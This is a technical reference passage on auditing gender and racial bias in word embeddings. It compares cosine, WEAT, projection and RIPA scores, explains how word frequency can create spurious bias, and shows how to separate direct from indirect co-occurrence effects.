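Both stereotypes have to be present for this to happen. Let m be the share of engineers who are men, and let a and b be the rates at which writers call male and female engineers handsome. The excess over a balanced corpus is

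m·a + (1 − m)·b − (a + b)/2 = (m − ½)(a − b)

This is zero if engineers are equally often men and women, or if writers use "handsome" equally for both. When both stereotypes are mild, their product is small, so the example loses only a seventh.

The effect is larger when we compare two adjectives with opposite stereotypes. Suppose "sentimental" has the reverse rates, 1% for men and 3% for women. The 600 mentions then include 4 + 6 = 10 sentimental engineers and 14 handsome ones, a difference of 40%. In a balanced corpus, there would be 12 of each.

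An audit that counts only pronouns misses the pairing of "handsome" with "engineer". Swapping "he" and "she" in half of the sentences about engineers would make "engineer" appear equally often with both, but it would still appear 14 times with "handsome" and 10 times with "sentimental". The link also exists in sentences with no pronoun. George and colleagues point out that an engineer of unstated gender is still more likely to be a man in such a corpus.

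What would need to change is the count for the two adjectives themselves. George and colleagues' general formula does this by first splitting the co-occurrence of words a and b according to a marker s, which records whether the surrounding words lean female, male or neither:

P(a, b) = Σ P(a | b, s) P(s | b) P(b), summed over the values of s

One correction replaces P(s | b), the gender mix of the contexts in which the word b appears, with P(s), the gender mix in the corpus as a whole. If b is "engineer", for example, this changes the proportion of male and female engineers but keeps the way writers describe each group. The method requires guessing the gender of a context from nearby words, and most contexts contain only weak clues.

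George and colleagues also trained GloVe on sentences with this structure. They made up 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, assigned half of each to women and half to men, and added 32,000 sentences of the form "he is an [adjective] [noun]" or "she is an [adjective] [noun]" to three million real ones. Each adjective appeared 100 times with each noun of the same stereotype and 60 times with each of the other nouns, a ratio of 1.67. The median WEAT effect size between the nouns and the adjectives was 1.998, almost the maximum, though a high effect size doesn't mean that the links were strong. The made-up words also appeared three times as often with one pronoun as with the other, so shared pronoun contexts must have contributed to the effect along with the 1.67 ratio.

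### What each degree of balance guarantees

Equal counts are the weakest guarantee of an unbiased vector. "He" is much more common than "she" in most text, so a word that appears equally often with each usually has a stronger direct association with "she", even before shared contexts or compression affect its vector.

Giving occupations equal rates with "she" and "he" removes their direct link to the pronouns, but this is not enough because the words around them also matter. "Nurse" could tilt towards "she" in the first table because "ward", "gentle", "engine" and "wrench" were unbalanced. Co-occurrence is symmetric, so if every neutral word in the vocabulary had equal rates with both pronouns, the rows for "she" and "he" would agree in all the neutral columns.

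Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested something similar on language models. They computed each word's count-based score, with "she" and "he" as seed words, in the Pile, a corpus used to train several of the models, and kept only sentences in which every word scored close to zero. Each sentence came in two versions that differed only in the pronoun. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models, which included Llama 2 and OLMo, were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences, and a stricter limit on the word scores changed little. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 preferred the male version. The test doesn't show why, because a model that had learned only that "he" is the more common pronoun would also fail it.

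A gender-symmetric corpus gives a much stronger guarantee. Write a′ for the counterpart of a word a, so that she′ is "he" and woman′ is "man". A neutral word is its own counterpart. The corpus is gender-symmetric if its co-occurrence counts satisfy

X(a′, b′) = X(a, b) for all words a and b

Summing the counts over b shows that "she" and "he" are equally frequent, as are the two words in every other pair. The PMI and PPMI values, M, therefore have the same symmetry as the counts. "She" and "he" have the same value for every neutral context, such as "ward", and their values for gendered contexts are swapped, so "she" has the same value with "woman" as "he" has with "man".

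Now take a neutral word w and compare its row with the rows for the two pronouns, summing over all contexts c:

w · she = Σ M(w, c) M(she, c) = Σ M(w, c′) M(he, c′) = w · he

The middle step uses the symmetry, and the last step holds because exchanging the contexts only changes the order of the sum. By the same argument, the rows for "she" and "he" have equal lengths, so w has the same cosine with both. For example, if we keep the row for "nurse" from the first table and set "she" to (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and "he" to (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), both dot products are 6 and both cosines are 0.69.

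Compressing a symmetric table preserves its symmetry. If we swap the gendered words in the best approximation of the table, we get another approximation with the same error. Since the best approximation is normally unique, the two must be the same. Skip-gram and GloVe start from random numbers, so a single training run may tilt a neutral word slightly toward one gender, but the opposite tilt is just as likely, and the average over many runs should be close to zero.

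*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) treats this kind of symmetry more generally. It derives the vectors for families of words whose co-occurrence statistics stay the same under a group of exchanges. The months are one such family, because replacing each month with the next leaves their statistics roughly unchanged, and their vectors form circles. Exchanging "he" and "she" would be the simplest case because it involves only two words.

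But symmetry does not constrain links between neutral words. "Handsome" and "engineer" are their own counterparts, so the condition requires only that X(handsome, engineer) equal itself, which is true of any corpus. Adding a copy of a corpus with all the gendered words exchanged makes it symmetric. This doubles the co-occurrences of "handsome" and "engineer", but it also doubles the frequency of each word and the size of the corpus, so their PMI does not change. Their cosine may fall slightly because they no longer share an excess of "he", but they still share all their neutral contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same point with a thought experiment. If we deleted every gendered word from an embedding, including unpaired ones such as "beard", "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football".

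The guarantee also covers only the pairs on the list. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a word can be balanced between "man" and "woman" but not between "policeman" and "policewoman". First names are a bigger gap, since "John" and "Mary" appear in many sentences with no other gendered word. If the list leaves names out, they are not exchanged, and "engineer" can stay close to "handsome" partly because both appear near "John". In experiments on rebalanced corpora, *It's All in the Name* (2019) found that exchanging gendered words reduced direct bias, but only versions that also exchanged names reduced indirect bias.

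## Scoring the vectors and ruling out frequency effects

Shared contexts can tilt a word's vector even when its co-occurrence counts are balanced, so an audit needs to score the vectors as well as count co-occurrences. Several scores exist, but they sometimes differ on whether a word leans female or male. All of them can also show a bias that comes only from how common the words are.

| score | what it needs | in its favour | weak point |
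|---|---|---|---|
| difference of mean cosines | a seed list for each group | gives each word its own score | its scale depends on the seed words |
| difference of centroid cosines | a seed list for each group | quirks of single seed words average out | tends to favour the group with more scattered seed words |
| projection on a gender direction | one pair of seed words, or several matched pairs | stays between −1 and 1 for vectors of length 1 | a few odd pairs can set the direction |
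| WEAT effect size | seed lists and two sets of target words | comes with a significance test | hides how large the differences are |

### How the scores differ

The difference of mean cosines is the s that WEAT starts from. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, showed that it is a projection in disguise. Scale every seed vector to length 1, average each group, and call the difference between the two averages m. Then

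s(w) = |m| cos(w, m)

No word can score higher than |m|, which depends on the seed words. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports that in the Google News vectors, the cosine is 0.61 between "she" and "he" and 0.77 between "woman" and "man". With a single pair, |m| is √(2 − 2cos), so the highest possible score is 0.88 for the first pair and 0.68 for the second. A score of 0.1 therefore indicates a stronger bias with "woman" and "man" than with "she" and "he". The same problem affects comparisons between two embeddings.

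The centroid score averages each group's seed vectors and then takes the word's cosine with each average. The result can differ from the mean cosine because the centroid cosine divides by the length of the average, which is short when the seed words point in different directions. Suppose a word has a mean cosine of 0.30 with both groups. If the female average has length 0.9 and the male average has length 0.6, the centroid cosines are 0.33 and 0.50, so the word seems to lean male. An auditor can avoid this by subtracting one average from the other before taking a cosine.

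Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction either by subtracting "he" from "she" or by taking the first principal component of ten such pairs, which is the direction along which the pairs vary most. Schröder and colleagues constructed a case where the second method fails. Two female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups differ horizontally, but the pairs vary most vertically, so the principal component is vertical. A word at (1, 0), the male average, therefore scores zero, while a word at (0, 1), equally close to both groups, gets the highest possible score. Something similar happened with real BERT vectors, where two of 25 word pairs mostly determined the direction.

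The method also depends on matching the words correctly. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled which female word was paired with which male word, the single dominant direction disappeared, although van der Togt and colleagues found a few seed sets for which shuffling made it clearer. A good precaution is to rank the whole vocabulary along the direction and read both ends. In *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016, Antoniak and Mimno found "herself", "ms" and "pregnant" at one end and "himself", "his", "baseball", "pitching" and the name of the pitcher Noah Syndergaard at the other, so the gender direction in that corpus partly captures baseball.

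The WEAT effect size d can't exceed 2 because it divides by the spread of the scores, and the gap between the two target sets is itself part of that spread. Take two sets of equal size. Let g be the gap between their average scores, and v the average variance of the scores within a set. The variance of all the scores together is v plus (g/2)², so

d = g / √(v + g²/4)

If the words within each set all have the same score, v is zero and d is g divided by g/2, which is 2. Any variation within the sets makes d smaller. For the four jobs scored earlier, g was 0.16 and v was 0.001, which gives 1.9.

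When each set has only one target word, the scores can't vary within a set, so d is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as seed words. The two scores differed by only 0.001, but d was still 2.0. Changing the seed words could also reverse a result. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "woman" and "man".

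A d of zero doesn't mean the vectors are unbiased either. If each target set has one strongly female job and one equally male job, the scores cancel out within each set. Schröder and colleagues also found that d can change in the wrong direction. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a short list of jobs separated the stereotypically male and female ones more cleanly than a longer list did, but had a lower d. They recommend using WEAT to confirm that a bias exists, but not to measure it. An audit that reports d should also report g and the score of every word.

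### How often the scores disagree

Zhang and colleagues scored the gender bias of 320 occupations in the Google News vectors, using ten gender pairs and several formulas. They measured agreement on the direction of the bias with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the same gender pair, the cosine difference agreed closely (0.83) with the relational inner product score, a variant that keeps the length of the word's vector. It agreed less (0.48) with a score based on how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender.

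Changing the word pair affected the results more than switching between the two similar formulas. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs. Chance alone would give 0.2%, so the pairs do have something in common, but for most occupations the direction depends on the pair. Singular and plural forms of a word could also differ. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

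Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared the same three formulas on vectors they trained on Wikipedia and two Reddit forums. Across words, the formulas' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. But when the gender pair changed, a single word's score usually changed differently depending on the formula. An auditor can therefore rank a long word list fairly safely with any of the three, but a claim about one word needs more support.

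Analogies are weaker evidence than any of these scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" appears mainly because "man" and "woman" have such similar vectors. Adding the difference between them to another word's vector barely changes it, so the answer is a near neighbour of that word. For example, the same method completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples".

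All of these scores compare two groups at a time. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) notes that static embeddings still have no standard measure of bias for overlapping groups, such as Black women.

### When word frequency looks like bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued in 2019 that word frequency can skew cosine similarity, because the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is and the cosine divides by that length. Suppose the vector for "nurse" has length 4 and a dot product of 6 with both "she" and "he". If "she" has length 3 and "he" has length 4, the cosines are 0.50 and 0.375, and "nurse" seems to lean female. WEAT therefore needs seed words of equal frequency. In the 2021 Wikipedia, "man" is almost twice as common as "woman", although Ethayarajh and colleagues thought frequency rarely mattered for gender because such words are about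 equally common in most corpora.

In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) scored the vocabulary of GloVe vectors trained on web text. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, 77% were closer to the male seed words. The share fell to 65% for the top 10,000 and 55% for the top 100,000. They took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English.

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, published the same year, Valentini and colleagues found a similar pattern and tested where it came from. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on the 2021 English Wikipedia (1.7 billion tokens) and scored about 222,000 words by the difference of mean cosines, using eight seed words for each gender. When they grouped the words by frequency, frequent words leaned male with both algorithms, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. The PMI score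 kept its slight male skew but showed no clear trend with frequency.

This pattern could have come from the Wikipedia text itself, if frequent words really do share more contexts with "he" in a way that PMI misses. To test this, the team made five copies of the corpus and shuffled all the words in each, which kept every word's frequency but removed any real association between words. They trained new vectors on each copy and averaged each word's five scores.

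| | frequent words | rare words |
|---|---|---|
| skip-gram, shuffled | male, large effect | slightly male |
| GloVe, shuffled | male, large effect | female |
| PMI, shuffled | slightly male | slightly male |

The large male effects began with words that occur about 10,000 times. Only 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but that 5% includes many of the words auditors care about. The "effect" is a group's average score divided by the spread of its scores, so like d it can be large when the cosines differ very little. The experiment proves that the scores can show a bias where none exists, but an auditor still has to compare the actual scores to find out how much of a particular result is spurious. To know how much of the 77% is real, someone would have to shuffle that web text and retrain GloVe on it.

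### Changing only the frequencies

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, looked for the cause. They added a third algorithm, FastText, which builds word vectors partly from pieces of words. In shuffled text, pairs of frequent words had high cosines with all three algorithms, and the two main directions of variation among the vectors followed frequency. The team suggests that frequent words in shuffled text each appear next to a broad sample of the vocabulary, so their contexts are nearly the same and little besides frequency shapes their vectors. Rare words have only a small, noisy sample of contexts, so their vectors scatter. The dependence on frequency appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried, so tuning the algorithm is unlikely to remove it.

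They then tested how much this affects a bias score. Using only "she" and "he" as seed words, they deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. The count for "she" hardly changed. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without changing how likely it is to appear near any particular word, so a good score should stay roughly the same.

With GloVe, scores for 4,384 words changed a great deal. Frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was now more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned female more strongly than "hostess" did, and "lioness" leaned male more strongly than "wrestler" did. Skip-gram had this problem mainly with frequent words. With FastText, every frequency group shifted, and eventually all the words leaned female.

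The team found similar shifts when they varied the frequency of "european" against "african" and of "poor" against "rich". The last gender corpus is extreme, with "she" about 330 times as common as "he". In the first, "she" is only 3.4 times as common, which is close to the ratio of "he" to "she" in the original Wikipedia. Frequency may not explain all of the change, because deleting sentences about men also removes some of the contexts that "battle" shares with other words, a problem the shuffled corpora don't have.

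### Names and racial bias

Names for different groups can differ in frequency much more than pronouns do. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used WEAT to measure whether Twitter users in 214 US metropolitan areas associated Black names with unpleasant words. They trained word2vec on a million tweets sampled evenly from all the areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. These are the standardised associations between an area's WEAT score and five other measures, where an asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

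| | no controls | standard controls | controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| implicit bias (reaction-time test) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| explicit bias (survey) | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

All five associations remained significant after applying the standard controls, including poverty, education and population, but none did after controlling only for how often Black names appeared relative to white names.

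Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to people using positive words more often than negative ones. Embeddings place rare words near other rare words, so a rare name ends up closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer in tweets from places where fewer Black people live, so WEAT measures more bias there regardless of what people write.

They call the result a complete artefact, which is a little too strong. The segregation figure is the same size after controlling for name frequency as it is with the standard controls, and only lost its significance. The study also compares areas without changing any text, so it can't prove the mechanism as the shuffled corpora can. However, three of the five associations had the wrong sign from the start, with more resentful areas showing less bias in their tweets, which is reason enough to doubt that the scores were measuring prejudice.

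### Four checks before trusting a score

The first step is to build a shuffled-corpus baseline by putting all the words of the corpus in random order, training new vectors with the same settings, and scoring the same targets with the same seed words. Five shuffles give a rough range for each target, and a target's real score fails if it falls inside that range. For example, if "engineer" scores −0.06 (male) in the real corpus and between −0.07 and −0.05 in the shuffled ones, frequency alone could explain its score. If "nurse" scores +0.10 (female) in the real corpus but slightly male in the shuffled ones, frequency can't explain why it leans female.

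Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one would probably overcorrect, because the frequency pattern was stronger in the shuffled vectors than in the real ones. Training on shuffled text also takes time. In the follow-up study, skip-gram needed 0.5 to 1.2 hours per pass through Wikipedia, so five shuffles with five passes each would take between 12 and 30 hours.

The next check is to match the frequencies of the seed words. In the eight-word lists that Valentini and colleagues used, the typical male word (by geometric mean) is 3.1 times as common as the typical female word. Dropping the pronouns leaves "daughter", "female", "woman", "sister" and "girl" against "son", "male", "man", "brother" and "boy", and the ratio falls to 1.26. A score that changes sign with the matched lists fails the check, though frequency might not be the cause, because the matched lists also have a larger share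 of family words and so differ in meaning. To separate the two explanations, one can keep the original seed words, duplicate random documents containing the rarer ones until the frequencies match, and retrain. For names, van Loon and colleagues advise measuring their relative frequency and controlling for it.

Even when the seed lists' frequencies match, auditors need to score each target with every reasonable list and publish all the results. If a word leans female with one list and male with another, the results don't establish a direction for it. It also helps to include words whose gender is known, because a seed pair that scores them poorly shouldn't be used on words like "nurse". Zhang and colleagues tried this with animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", and the average agreement between the cosine difference and the true gender was only 0.42. With "female" and "male" as the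 pair, it was 0.08.

Finally, training the vectors more than once shows how much the scores vary between runs. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings for each combination of corpus and algorithm, and most words had acceptably consistent scores. Consistency was poor for only 0.1% of the full vocabulary, about ten times the rate among 10,000 frequent words. Antoniak and Mimno instead trained on 20 random resamples of the documents, which also shows whether a few articles are responsible for a result. George and colleagues report the minimum, median and maximum scores over ten embeddings. If the range includes zero, the direction of the bias is uncertain, and if two words swap places between runs, so is their ranking.

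Averaging over repeated runs can't replace the shuffled baseline, because the frequency effect pushes scores the same way in every run. Du and colleagues found that more frequent words tend to have more consistent scores, and with skip-gram, frequency also distorts these words' scores the most.

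## Separating direct from indirect association

"Nurse" may still be closer to "she" than to "he" after the checks for word frequency, seed words and repeated training. This association may be direct, coming from passages that mention nurses and women together, or indirect, coming from contexts that "nurse" and "she" share. Only passages that mention both are direct evidence that writers present nurses as women, so an auditor needs to know how much of the score those passages can explain.

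### Splitting a score by context word

The cosine between two rows of a co-occurrence table is a sum with one term per context word, so the difference between two cosines splits up in the same way. If M(w, c) is the table's value for word w and context c, then c contributes

M(w, c) M(she, c) / (|w| |she|) − M(w, c) M(he, c) / (|w| |he|)

These are the contributions for the invented "nurse" table, where "nurse" had equal rates with both pronouns:

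| | he | she | ward | gentle | engine | wrench | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine with "she" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| cosine with "he" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| difference | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

"Ward" supplies 0.29 of the gap and "gentle" 0.39.

These figures don't measure the effect of removing a context, which for cosines can be found only by recomputing without it. Deleting the "ward" column leaves a gap of 0.69, slightly larger than before, because the rows get shorter and those for "nurse" and "she" become identical. Dot products don't have this problem. The gap between them is 7, "ward" contributes 3, and deleting it leaves 4.

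Trained vectors have no column for "ward", since each of their few hundred numbers mixes many contexts. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, the published version of their 2018 preprint, get the columns back by multiplying each word vector by the context vector of every word in the vocabulary. For skip-gram they then convert the product x to a probability:

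e(w, c) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = w · c

This is the probability, according to skip-gram's classifier, that the pair came from the text rather than a random draw. For GloVe, they use the dot product unchanged. Their Wikipedia vocabulary had 197,549 words, so each word has a row of that length, and its bias score splits by context as in the small table.

This is how Rekabsaz and colleagues found "midwife" and similar contexts behind the female lean of "nurse". The male lean of "captain" came mostly from "commanded", "capt", "quartermaster", "enlisted" and the name "Hugh". In the preprint, they sorted such contexts into three groups. Some stand for a gender and little else, such as "woman". Others mix gender with another idea, as "matron" does with running a school's medical care. The rest are neutral by definition, such as "midwife". They argued that only words like "woman" belong in a gender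 score. First names complicate this argument because a reader can infer that a captain is a man from "Hugh" about as clearly as from "he", so a score that ignores names also ignores some direct evidence.

Their alternative keeps only the columns for 28 female and 28 male seed words. It averages a word's rebuilt values for the female seed words and subtracts the average for the male ones. They call this a first-order score, but it can differ from a count because the rebuilt values come from compressed vectors. In the earlier "midwife" example, compression alone gave a balanced "nurse" a much higher value for "she" than for "he", so a score built from those values would show a female lean that isn't in the counts. It makes sense to compute the score from the raw counts too. If a word is balanced in the counts but biased in the rebuilt table, compression is the likely cause. If it is balanced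 in both and biased only by cosine, the auditor should look at shared contexts.

### Which score tracks the job market

Rekabsaz and colleagues compared both kinds of score with the percentage of women in US occupations. They used Department of Labor figures for 40 jobs and 2015 census data for 96. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. "Direct" is the seed-word score just described, and "cosine" is the difference of mean cosines.

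| | direct, 40 jobs | cosine, 40 jobs | direct, 96 jobs | cosine, 96 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI rows, uncompressed | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GloVe | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| skip-gram | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

In their preprint, Rekabsaz and colleagues described the direct score as consistently better, although GloVe's cosine score was ahead on the 40 jobs in their table. In the published version, they note this exception when discussing the results, but in the introduction they still claim higher correlations for all the models and both lists.

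The lead is also uncertain because there are only 40 jobs. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.81, which includes the other score's 0.55. Comparing the two scores on the same jobs is a more sensitive test, but even if the scores correlated with each other at 0.9, a difference of 0.11 would be borderline significant.

Plain counting didn't have the same advantage in the 2021 experiments by Valentini and colleagues. On an earlier copy of Wikipedia, the Pearson correlations with women's share of each occupation were 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. The difference may be partly due to how the seed words were combined. Valentini and colleagues pooled the counts for all the seed words of a gender, whereas Rekabsaz and colleagues averaged over seed words, which gives "stepdaughter" as much weight as "she". Smoothing may matter too.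 In Rekabsaz and colleagues' results for GloVe, the direct score reached only 0.38 on the 40 jobs when calculated from the table GloVe starts from, but 0.56 when they rebuilt the table from the trained vectors. Some of their direct score's success may therefore have come from the embedding.

Using jobs as the yardstick has a more basic problem. The preprint explicitly assumes that gender bias in text reflects gender differences in the world. But writers tend to mention what is unusual, such as a nurse being male, and an encyclopedia has many articles about people who worked a century ago. A score could therefore match today's job market better while describing the text less accurately. Scores can also correlate with outside data for reasons other than bias in the text. For example, van Loon and colleagues traced links between WEAT scores and regional racial bias to the frequency of names.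 The job figures are therefore only weak evidence that direct scores measure a corpus better.

Shared contexts can lower a measured bias as well as raise it. After Rekabsaz and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale, "nurse" and "housekeeper" were more strongly associated with women by the direct score than by cosine. The cosine can dilute a word's strong direct link to women if most of the word's other contexts are neutral.

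### Ten standard tests, split in two

Job titles and gender are only one kind of association. In 2025, Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, split all ten of the original WEAT tests into a direct and an indirect version. Caliskan and colleagues had run these tests on GloVe vectors, which by default are the sum of a word vector w and a context vector u. The product of two such sums has four parts:

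(w₁ + u₁) · (w₂ + u₂) = w₁ · w₂ + u₁ · u₂ + w₁ · u₂ + u₁ · w₂

The first two parts compare the contexts of the two words, and the last two track how often the words appear together. A WEAT score on these vectors therefore can't show which kind of association produced it.

Apsel and Jones trained no vectors. They took 67.2 million tokens of cleaned web text and replaced the cosine in the WEAT formula with one of two measures. For direct association they used PPMI with a window of five words on each side. For indirect association they used second-order co-occurrence PMI, which works as follows:

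1. For each of the two words, list the contexts with the highest PMI. Common words get longer lists.
2. Find the contexts on the first word's list that also have a positive PMI with the second word, raise each of those PMI values to a power, and add them up.
3. Divide by the length of the list, do the same starting from the second word, and add the two results.

The effect sizes below are on the usual WEAT scale, with a maximum of 2. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

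| test | words per target set | direct | indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers and insects, pleasantness | 25 | 1.02* | 1.39* |
| instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 25 | 1.37* | 1.31* |
| white and Black names, pleasantness | 39 | 0.92* | 0.91* |
| white and Black names, second set | 18 | 0.82* | 0.54 |
| same names, shorter pleasantness lists | 18 | 0.63* | −0.18 |
| male and female names, career and family | 8 | 1.67* | 1.40* |
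| mathematics and arts, gender | 8 | 1.20* | 0.45 |
| science and arts, gender | 8 | 1.33* | 0.25 |
| mental and physical illness, permanence | 6 | 0.34 | 1.71* |
| young and old people's names, pleasantness | 8 | 0.88* | 0.56 |

Nine tests were significant with direct co-occurrence and five with indirect. Auditors who counted co-occurrences in ordinary web text would have found nearly all of the best-known biases, but would have missed the one about mental illness.

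The count of significant results, nine direct to five indirect, exaggerates the difference between the two measures. Three of the indirect results that missed significance had effect sizes of about 0.5, and the average effect sizes over all ten tests were 1.02 and 0.83. Many of the word sets are small, so a moderate effect can easily fail to reach significance. The results also depend heavily on the choice of words. With the same 36 names, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words with shorter lists changed the indirect effect from 0.54 to −0.18.

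Apsel and Jones also adjusted two settings of the indirect measure by hand, the power in the second step and a number that controls the length of the lists. They chose the values that best separated similar words from merely related ones in published ratings. This tuning is reasonable because it doesn't involve the bias tests, but other values could have moved borderline results, such as the 0.54 for names (p = 0.059), across the significance threshold.

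In the mental-illness test, words for both mental and physical illness appeared directly with words for permanence more than with words for temporariness. When association was measured by shared contexts, mental illness was closer to the temporary words and physical illness to the permanent ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may avoid calling mental illness unstable outright and express the stereotype indirectly. Grammar could be part of the explanation, because words of the same part of speech tend to share contexts. The mental-illness words are adjectives such as "gloomy" and "tearful", while most of the physical-illness words are nouns such as "influenza" and "cancer". The temporary words are all adjectives, while the permanent ones include the adverbs "always" and "forever". Each set has six words, so replacing a few would show whether the result depends on part of speech.

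Breaking each effect into its parts also helps explain the direct results. Men's names appeared about equally with career and family words, so the gender and career effect came entirely from women's names, which appeared much more with family words than with career words. In the test with 39 names per group, white names had higher direct scores than Black names with both pleasant and unpleasant words. Prejudice alone wouldn't produce that pattern. A likelier cause is that Black names are rarer, so in a corpus of this size more of their possible pairings never occur, and PPMI scores those pairings as zero. The direct version of a test therefore needs the same frequency checks as the vectors.

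### What training adds to the counts

Neither of Apsel and Jones's measures shows what an embedding algorithm does to a particular word. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed a score in 2019 that allows this comparison, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a pair of seed words x and y, such as "woman" and "man", it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This is a projection on the gender direction that keeps the length of w. Keeping the length makes it possible to work out what the score would be if the vectors reproduced the corpus exactly. In that case, the product of w with a context vector is PMI minus log k. Assume also that each context vector is the word vector times a constant λ. Then w · (x − y) equals [PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y)] / λ, since the log k terms cancel. The difference in brackets is the count-based score from the second section of this reference, so

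expected RIPA(w) = (1 / λ) log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ] / |x − y|

The distance |x − y| can also be calculated from the corpus, as the square root of [α − PMI(x, y) − log P(x, y)] / λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues took λ to be 1 and estimated α as −1.

For example, suppose "nurse" is twice as likely near "woman" as near "man", so its count-based score is 0.69, and PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) is −10. The distance is √(−1 + 10) = 3, so the expected RIPA is 0.69/3 = 0.23. If the trained vector scores 1.0, direct co-occurrence explains 0.23 of that, and the other 0.77 comes from shared contexts, compression or noise. If a word is equally likely near both, its expected score is zero and direct co-occurrence explains none of its RIPA.

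By this calculation, direct co-occurrence predicted 18% of the female lean of "nurse" in the Wikipedia vectors and 14% of the lean of "housekeeper" (0.132 of 0.927). The randomly chosen words barely changed on average, but some individual words changed considerably. "Ballpark" fell from 0.254 male to 0.050, and "hormonal" rose from 0.326 female to 0.551.

The team's choice of stereotyped words may exaggerate how much training adds to their gender lean. The team took the words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' analogies, which came from another word2vec embedding. A word was more likely to be on the list if word2vec had already given it a strong gender lean. If the algorithm tends to make similar errors on different corpora, training would increase the lean of those words again. Choosing the words by survey or from job statistics would avoid this problem.

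Noise is the other difficulty. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the vectors reproduce a pair's PMI less accurately when the pair has few co-occurrences, and that one cannot tell from the vectors alone how few there were. They therefore attached no significance test to RIPA. For a rare word, a large gap between the expected and actual scores means little unless it persists when the embeddings are retrained on resampled text.

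### Noise in the text or a property of the vectors?

Researchers disagree about whether the indirect part of a score should count as bias. Rekabsaz and colleagues wrote in the preprint that neutral context words make the measurement misleading. For example, in a corpus where every midwife is a woman and nurses are as often men as women, articles about hospitals might mention both jobs. "Nurse" and "she" would then share the context "midwife", which would give "nurse" a female-leaning score. A historian would be wrong to conclude from that score that the corpus portrays nurses as women.

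But the gender lean still matters to someone who uses the vectors, because a search engine that ranks pages by cosine has no step that discounts "midwife". The lean also doesn't depend on one scoring formula. Rekabsaz and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 finding by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg that a classifier could still recover the gender lean of words after debiasing had removed the explicit gender direction. George and colleagues also describe indirect bias as resistant to earlier attempts to remove it.

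An experiment by Schlechtweg and colleagues also suggests that skip-gram learns indirect information. They took a million sentences of web text, added artificial pairs that linked words to the contexts of their contexts, and tested how well the resulting similarity scores matched human ratings. The extra pairs improved uncompressed PPMI rows in one of three settings but never improved skip-gram or compressed PPMI vectors, as one would expect if those vectors already contained the information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the pairs made the skip-gram and compressed PPMI vectors worse, which the team hadn't predicted.

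Much of the disagreement disappears once auditors state whether their claim is about the text or the vectors. If it is about the vectors, every context is relevant, and the full score is the right one to report. For a claim about the text, the direct score is the safer starting point. Rekabsaz and colleagues take roughly this position in the published version of their paper, where they drop the word "mislead" and tell readers to decide first what they mean by bias.

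Some indirect association is useful even for a claim about text, though, and not only because it covers synonyms. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the example of a stereotype linking girls to pink. Writers may seldom put "girl" next to "pink" but often describe girls' clothes and, elsewhere, pink clothes. A direct score would miss this stereotype because it lies in the shared context. A cosine would include that context along with many irrelevant ones. Rekabsaz and colleagues leave open which measure is best for such cases.

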